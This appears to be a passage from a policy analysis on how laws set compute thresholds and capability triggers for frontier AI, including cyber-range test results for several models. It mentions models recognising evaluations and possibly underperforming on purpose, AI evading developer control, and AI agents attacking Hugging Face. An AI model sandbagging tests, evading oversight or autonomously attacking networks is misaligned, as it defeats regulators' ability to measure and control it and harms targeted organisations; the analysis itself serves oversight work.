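Proposals for international agreements differ widely on the right figure. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four proposals that state compute thresholds. They would prohibit training at levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Two would prohibit the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP model in the earlier example, and the other two would allow it with licensing or monitoring.

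### Compute that the thresholds leave out

A model's performance depends on the compute used to run it, called inference compute, as well as the compute used to train it. A developer can improve answers by having the model reason at length before answering, or produce a hundred answers and select the best. *Beyond Training* found no existing regime that attaches duties to inference compute. It suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training FLOP in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a model that makes heavy use of inference compute. These figures are illustrative, but a reduction of that size would take a model from California's threshold to well below the EU's.

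One possible fix is to count both training and inference compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of their logarithms. With equal weights, a model that used 10^26 FLOP in training and 10^12 per answer would score 26 + 12 = 38, and so would one that used 10^24 in training and 10^14 per answer. This sum probably tracks ability better than training compute alone. But it is a poor legal trigger because customers can choose how long a model works on a problem, so the same model could be exempt when it answers a quick question and regulated when it works overnight.

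Distillation creates a different gap, because a small "student" model trained on the outputs of a large "teacher" acquires much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. A student with 30 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, even if its teacher needed 2 × 10^26. New York's original act defined a frontier model in two alternative ways, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*, and the second covered certain models distilled from a frontier model. New York dropped this provision, one of the better answers to the problem, when it amended the act to copy California's law.

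Developers and regulators can also disagree about what counts toward a model's total training compute. For example, a lab might use an existing model to write a trillion tokens of practice problems for a new one. The recitals that explain the EU AI Act's rules list synthetic data generation as part of cumulative training compute. SB 53 lists the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", and it is unclear whether writing the practice problems falls under any of them.

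SB 53 is also unclear about whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's frontier model is itself a frontier developer. The definition of a frontier model counts the computing power used for both the original training and later fine-tuning, which suggests that the modified model is still a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", so a company that did only the fine-tuning can argue that it is not one. This seems the better reading, because otherwise a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model on one graphics card could have the same duties as a frontier lab.

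### Compute as a first filter

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and considers fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The evidence on efficiency and distillation supports her first point. Carnegie gives the example of DeepSeek's models, which fell below California's threshold in 2025 although US government testing found them far more vulnerable to hijacking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

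Defenders of thresholds can accept most of this and still argue that compute is an easy way to decide which models deserve a closer look, and that it doesn't have to measure danger for that purpose. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, compute has served as a reasonable proxy for capability because it is quantifiable and detectable and depends on chips from a concentrated supply chain. Compute is also known before release, and usually before training, when nobody can yet test what the model can do.

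Compute is also easier to check than a car's SAE level, which depends on the maker's design intent. An AI developer calculates its own compute, but once it is clear what to include, the calculation has a right answer. Investigators can use chip records and electricity bills to help check it.

If a harmless model exceeds the compute threshold, its developer has to write unnecessary reports, though in the EU it can try to rebut the presumption. That error is tolerable, but missing a dangerous model is more serious because its developer may have no duty to tell anyone about it. A threshold is therefore easiest to defend where officials have another way to reach the models it misses. In the EU, the Commission can designate such models, but SB 53 gives California's officials no equivalent power.

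### Regulating large developers instead of models

Another proposal is to regulate large developers rather than classify their models. A company that spends billions of dollars on frontier AI would have to manage the risks of everything it builds, including small distilled models, models that rely on inference compute, and systems it uses only internally. Nobody would need to decide whether an update created a new model or whether synthetic data counted towards a compute threshold. The company would also still be covered if its training became more efficient.

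SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act already use a revenue test to decide which companies have the heavier duties. From January 2027, New York will also require large frontier developers to file disclosure statements and will publish a list of those that have filed, which will make these companies easier to identify. But both laws still apply only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A developer with $10 billion in revenue that keeps every training run at 9 × 10^25 operations has no duties under either law.

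Revenue alone would be a poor substitute. It would exempt a laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing, even if its models were among the most capable in the world. It would also cover a supermarket chain that trained a small model to manage its stock. Annual spending on AI research and computing would better identify who is building frontier models, though companies could dispute which costs to include, just as they dispute which FLOP to count.

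Developer size also has little to do with danger if a risky ability becomes cheap to build. A small company could distil a risky model and publish it, and a law limited to large developers would not apply. Regulation by developer size therefore works best alongside a test for the model, where meeting either test triggers at least basic duties. California and New York require both tests for most duties, as the Carnegie Endowment notes of California's SB 53. Requiring both keeps the laws narrow but makes it easier for developers to fall outside them.

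California is still deciding which companies SB 53 should cover. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report on putting the law into practice, lists this choice among the design decisions that will shape the state's approach for years. Legislators had already raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million while drafting the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

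### Who can change the number

Since any fixed threshold will age, it matters how quickly someone can replace it.

| Rule | Who can change the number | How |
|---|---|---|
| EU presumption, 10^25 | European Commission | A delegated act, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects |
| EU indicators, 10^23 and one-third | European Commission | New guidelines |
| California's SB 53, 10^26 and $500 million | State legislature | A new statute, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
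| New York's RAISE Act, 10^26 and $500 million | State legislature | A new statute, with yearly advice from the responsible office from 2028 |

The EU has the most flexible system. The AI Act provides for changes to its compute threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can make these changes through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers the Act gives it, so the EU does not have to pass the whole law again.

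In California, the Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. SB 53 requires it to prefer definitions that let a company determine early and simply whether the law covers it, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on timing and simplicity but less well on outside verification. The department can only recommend a change. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition, but the legislature removed that power, according to the Assembly committee.

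New York's office has broad power to make rules "to implement" the act and may consider additional reporting requirements. It probably could not use that power to lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, because the figure is part of the statute's definition and a regulation cannot normally contradict a statute.

The legislature has a good reason to keep control of the threshold: an official who can lower it can impose duties on companies the legislature meant to exempt. Investors may worry about that even if it never happens. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, it reassured companies that only new legislation could change the bill's $100 million threshold for computing costs.

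The disadvantage is delay. If a threshold is meant to cover a fixed ability, and the compute needed for that ability falls threefold a year, a threshold that lawmakers revise every two years will be nine times too high just before each revision. A legislature could allow faster updates and still keep some control by letting an agency choose any figure between, say, 10^25 and 10^26, with several months' notice. Companies planning a training run in that range would know that the rules might soon apply to them.

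## Capability triggers and how to draft them

A capability trigger is a rule that applies once a model is shown to have a specified ability, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network. It directly targets the ability that worries legislators, whereas a compute threshold only helps predict it. But someone has to test the model, and two competent testers can get different results.

A complete trigger has six parts: an act, a test of that act, the conditions of the test, a tester, a pass mark and a legal consequence. The British driving test has all six. The candidate must drive safely on public roads, in a roadworthy car, with an official examiner watching. A candidate who makes more than 15 minor faults or one serious fault fails, and passing leads to a full licence. Without the pass mark, an examiner could fail anyone who stalled once.

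A learner driver wants to pass the test, but an AI developer has little reason to help a tester get the best performance out of its model. If the model passes a test of a dangerous ability, the developer takes on extra duties or may be unable to release it.

### The EU's power to designate models

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold only if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users.

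This trigger has a decision-maker and a consequence, but no fixed test or pass mark. Suppose a small distilled model programs as well as the leading models but is much worse at everything else. The Commission could reasonably designate it or decline to. That flexibility is tolerable because designation brings duties to assess and reduce risks, not a ban. The provider can also ask the Commission to reconsider, but only once six months have passed since the designation.

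The standard is also relative, so a dangerous model could fall outside it once the leading models improve. The same could happen under SB 53, which focuses on models at the frontier.

### Catastrophic risk in SB 53

California's SB 53 defines the harm instead. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of the following:

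- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition gives fairly precise figures for the size of the harm but none for its probability. A "material" risk could mean one chance in 100 or one in 10,000. The single-incident requirement could also exclude serious harm. If a model carried out 200 attacks on different companies, each causing $10 million in damage, the total would be $2 billion, but lawyers would argue about whether the attacks were one incident. New York's law has the same requirement, but a federal draft from June 2026 omitted it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

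This definition determines which dangers a large developer's safety framework must address, while compute and revenue determine which developers SB 53 covers. The developer chooses its own thresholds for judging whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. In effect, the legislature wrote the first part of a capability trigger and left companies to write the test and the pass mark. Companies know their models best, and SB 53 requires them to follow the frameworks they publish. But a company that sets a very high threshold can comply with its framework without doing much.

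### Companies' own thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity that a model can reach in either of two ways. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems, and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

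This is much more informative than "a serious cyberattack", because it describes the targets and rules out human help. But it doesn't specify a success rate, and "many", "hardened" and "novel" are open to argument. OpenAI partly made up for this with a cautious standard of proof. It treated an upcoming Astra model as potentially Critical because preliminary results were strong enough that it "cannot rule out" that level, and it expanded testing of its safeguards and security controls. Under this standard, uncertainty leads to more precautions, which is sensible when the tests are immature.

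Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns help with known kinds of weapon, and the higher one novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that the tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

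With two thresholds, a company can tighten its precautions in stages. A legislature could copy that structure, but it would probably not want the same company to write the threshold, judge the results and bear the burden of tighter precautions if the threshold is crossed.

### The three federal proposals

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which is law. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and four other members (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim,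 Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside AI companies |
| Main requirement | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards |
| Power to stop a model | Government can block dangerous models | Government can withhold approval | Commerce Secretary can block release |

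MONITOR would create a licensing system, so it needs one test to decide which models require approval and another to decide which of them get it. A compute threshold could serve as the first test, but the second requires judging what the model can do and how well its safeguards work.

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows how small differences in wording can change how a model is tested. Its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows SB 53's, with the same figures and single-incident requirement. But it refers to weapons assistance "that is not publicly available" instead of expert-level assistance, and it adds cyber weapons. Under California's wording, a tester would compare the model's help with an expert's, while under the federal wording, the tester would check whether people could get the same help elsewhere.

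SB 53 and the July bill also treat a loss of control differently. Under SB 53, it is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, while the July bill has no such condition. If officials applied the July bill to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, they would therefore have to ask whether OpenAI had lost control of a frontier model, but not whether anyone was hurt. The federal wording is better for early warning because officials do not have to wait for an injury.

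Other parts of the July bill are less precise. An independent verifier would have to judge whether a very large developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh it. That could mean comparing faster drug discovery with a small chance of a deadly attack, and the bill sets no common unit for the comparison. The government could also issue emergency orders after a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, that could cover any model that already poses a catastrophic risk, even if no disaster is near, so the word "imminent" would add almost nothing.

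SAFE AI also has an emergency power. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says it would apply when models pose "a serious and immediate danger". This trigger is closer to the ordinary meaning of an emergency, though officials would still need evidence of what the model could do.

SAFE AI is also the only one of the three that addresses how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to specify and keep to limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities". One possible unit for such a limit is the time horizon used by METR, an independent evaluator. This is the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would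 take to do them. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on a set of mostly software tasks.

That rate also illustrates the main objection to SAFE AI, that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the trend continued, time horizons would double five times in that period and become 32 times as long. Standards based on the models available when the bill passed would be badly out of date before anyone had to meet them.

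### Who should run the tests

The proposals also differ on who should do the testing. Supporters of FRONTIER want private verifiers because fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology. Capitol Releases quotes Andrew Freedman of Fathom, who favours "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Under the July bill, each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the government would license it only if it was independent of the AI industry and its plan was adequate. A verifier could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete.

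Several verifiers could try different methods and catch one another's mistakes, but if developers could choose among them, verifiers might compete by being lenient. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a regulatory blueprint from OpenAI, notes that there are only about five frontier labs, so government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry. It also warns that a testing requirement is only as effective as CAISI's ability to keep up with new models. With so few companies to cover, a well-staffed public tester seems simpler, and private firms could still repeat tests when a developer disputes a result.

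### What changes a test result

Even an independent tester's result depends on how hard the tester tries. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. For an earlier range, "The Last Ones", it plotted the number of attack steps a model completed against the number of tokens it used, up to 100 million per run. The institute reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts. A legal test that capped each run at 10 million tokens might have produced a different result for the same model.

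Test results also depend on the version of the model. A later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished the same range in six of ten attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With a 50% pass mark, the earlier version would have failed and the later one would have passed, under the same product name. A law therefore has to specify which version the tester must examine and when an update requires a new test.

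With only ten attempts each, however, the difference between three and six successes could easily be due to chance. Suppose a rule required at least six successes in 12 runs. A model that succeeds 40% of the time in the long run would reach that mark in about one test in three. If repeat tests were allowed, a developer could keep testing until the model fell short, or a regulator until it passed.

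The choice of test can matter more than any of this. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, well above its predecessor's, but the model solved none of the "Elite" challenges. Yet it solved the AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range in every run it completed. A trigger based on the Institute's range would have covered GPT-6 Astra, but one that required success on an Elite challenge would have missed it.

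Test conditions also differ from real ones. The AI Security Institute said its earlier ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. That makes an attack easier than it would be against a well-defended company.

Another problem is that models may recognise a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model behaves. This is more worrying for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual but cannot gain an ability, such as breaking into a network, by recognising it. The danger in an ability test is that the model might deliberately do worse than it could.

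A capability test is more informative when the model succeeds than when it fails. If a model takes over a network under fair conditions, it clearly has that capability. If it fails, the reason may be a small budget, a poor prompt or the model performing below its ability. Drafters should therefore let a failed test count as evidence that the model lacks the capability only if the tester can show a serious attempt to make the model succeed.

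Finally, tests become too easy as models improve. In April 2026 a model completed The Last Ones, a test on a small and weakly defended network, for the first time. By December two models had solved a test on a much harder network in every completed run. A test that one model always passes cannot show how much more capable the next model is, so a statute that names a particular test may need amending within a year. It is safer for the statute to describe the kind of test and let an agency update the details.

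### Fair notice, and what an agency may define

American courts can strike down a law as unconstitutionally vague if it fails to give people fair notice of what it requires or fails to give officials enough guidance to prevent arbitrary enforcement. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required people stopped by the police to produce "credible and reliable" identification. The law did not explain what identification would qualify, so each officer could decide.

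Courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation, especially when the penalties are civil. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a local rule requiring a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. It reasoned that businesses can study the rules in advance and may be able to ask officials what they mean. Frontier AI developers have lawyers who can do this, so a civil rule about "serious" cyberattacks might well survive a vagueness challenge, though a criminal law with the same definition would be harder to defend.

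*Johnson v. United States* (2015) suggests a more specific problem with ability tests. The Supreme Court struck down a provision that lengthened prison sentences for people whose earlier crimes involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime and estimate its risk, instead of looking at what the defendant had done. The Court did not object to applying a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. By analogy, a judge deciding whether a model is "able to conduct a serious cyberattack" may have to imagine an attack, but could examine an actual event if the trigger were whether the model passed a stated test.

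Congress can leave some of the details to an agency, but it has to do so clearly. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts decide what an ambiguous statute means and no longer defer to an agency just because its reading is reasonable. The Court recognised, however, that a statute may expressly give an agency the power to define a term. A court then checks whether the agency stayed within that power and gave good reasons. Congress must also supply a principle to guide the agency, a requirement the Court applied fairly leniently in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

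If Congress regulated "dangerous models" without saying who defines them, CAISI's definition would carry limited weight in court. CAISI's choices would have a much firmer legal basis if Congress instead directed it to set the tests and thresholds for identifying models that can break into hardened networks without human help.

Existing proposals vary in how much power they give officials to change a trigger. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced AI system, but Congress would have to approve it, according to Biometric Update. The July FRONTIER bill would let an official raise its coverage thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. It would also require the official to cover every developer whose activities present catastrophic risk, and to take account of gains in efficiency. When developers need less compute to produce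 a dangerous ability, taking account of that gain would mean lowering the threshold, which the official could not do.

### Redrafting a trigger for cyberattacks

Suppose a bill imposes extra duties on the developer of "a model able to conduct a serious cyberattack autonomously". "Able" could mean succeeding once in a thousand attempts or nearly always. "Serious" could describe the target, the damage or the skill involved. "Autonomously" leaves open whether a person may choose the target or help when the model gets stuck.

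The redraft below would apply if the model took full control of a simulated company network in a test by CAISI, under these conditions:

1. Independent security reviewers have approved the network's design, and nobody has deliberately planted a way in.
2. Monitoring software and human defenders are active throughout.
3. The model starts with only the access stated in a test plan that CAISI has published.
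4. A person gives the model its goal and then provides no further help.
5. The developer has switched off the safeguards that make the model refuse cyberattacks.
6. The model succeeds in at least six of 12 completed runs, with up to $1,000 of computing per run. CAISI repeats any run that an outside fault interrupts.
7. The developer may demand one repeat by a second approved tester within 14 days. The duties apply in the meantime, and a court may review whether the testers followed the rules.

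CAISI should publish these conditions but keep the network itself secret. The developer would then have fair notice but could not train the model on that network.

The sentence about interrupted runs covers something that has happened. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs of the AI Security Institute's hardest range before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Its success rate is 92% if the stopped run counts and 100% if it doesn't. The difference doesn't matter at a pass mark of six, but it could determine whether a system passes when its result is closer to the mark.

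The pass mark is a policy choice. If attackers can keep trying at little cost, even a 10% success rate is dangerous. At that rate and $168 a run, each success would cost an average of $1,680 in computing. Against active defenders, a failed attempt may alert the target and spoil later ones, so a higher pass mark is easier to justify.

### Applying the redraft to GPT-6.2 Astra

Zero Energy, the range that GPT-6.2 Astra solved, simulates a company network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the AI Security Institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, says the range's designers worked from a model of likely threats and had its security design reviewed. The Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run without human help, at a median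 cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Its true success rate could still be below 100%, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would succeed in 12 runs in a row about one time in 20. But even 78% is far above the redraft's pass mark.

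The result is harder to interpret because the Institute tested the model with its cyber safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model extra starting access.

| Drafting choice | Wording that the result satisfies | Wording that it leaves unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A hardened simulated network | A real company's network |
| Defences | Security controls only | Active defenders as well |
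| Starting access | Whatever access the test provided | Only the access stated in advance |
| Human help | None after the goal | None (the same) |
| Safeguards | Off | On, as in the public version |
| Success rate | Any pass mark, up to 12 out of 12 | None |
| Tester | Any government institute | CAISI only |

The redraft would therefore not yet apply to GPT-6.2 Astra, because CAISI did not run the test, there were no defenders, and the model had access it should not have had. The model might still pass a test that met the redraft's conditions. The original wording could be read either way. A regulator would say that the model broke into a hardened network by itself, and OpenAI could reply that an attack on a simulation with no defenders, helped by the extra access, was not "serious".

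The answer is clearer under OpenAI's "Critical" level because it does not mention defenders. The AI Security Institute believes the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating for both models, which also did original security research during the tests.

The extra starting access is the easiest problem to fix. Repeating all 12 runs with the correct access would cost about $2,000 in computing at the median price, far less than a lawsuit over how much the error helped, so the redraft sends disputes to a second tester before a court. Adding defenders would cost more because skilled people would have to watch each run for hours.

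Whether the test should require defenders depends on what the rule triggers. If the rule only requires a developer to notify officials and protect the model from theft, waiting for a test with defenders is too slow, because many organisations have weak defences. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result by urging organisations to reassess their resilience now. If the rule would block a release, the developer has a stronger case for insisting on realistic conditions.

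Testers should switch off a model's safeguards when deciding how well a company must guard it against theft, because a thief could remove them. When deciding whether the public may use the model, they should leave the safeguards on and have experts try to get round them. A model with a dangerous ability and excellent safeguards could then be lawful to sell, but the company holding it would still need very strong security.

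A legislature could therefore write two triggers. The first would be the redraft without conditions 2 and 3, with the AI Security Institute accepted as a tester. It would already cover GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI would have to notify officials and secure the model. The second would require a test with active defenders and the safeguards on, and would determine whether the government could stop the model's release. The Zero Energy result would not satisfy the second trigger, but it would be a good reason to run that test immediately.
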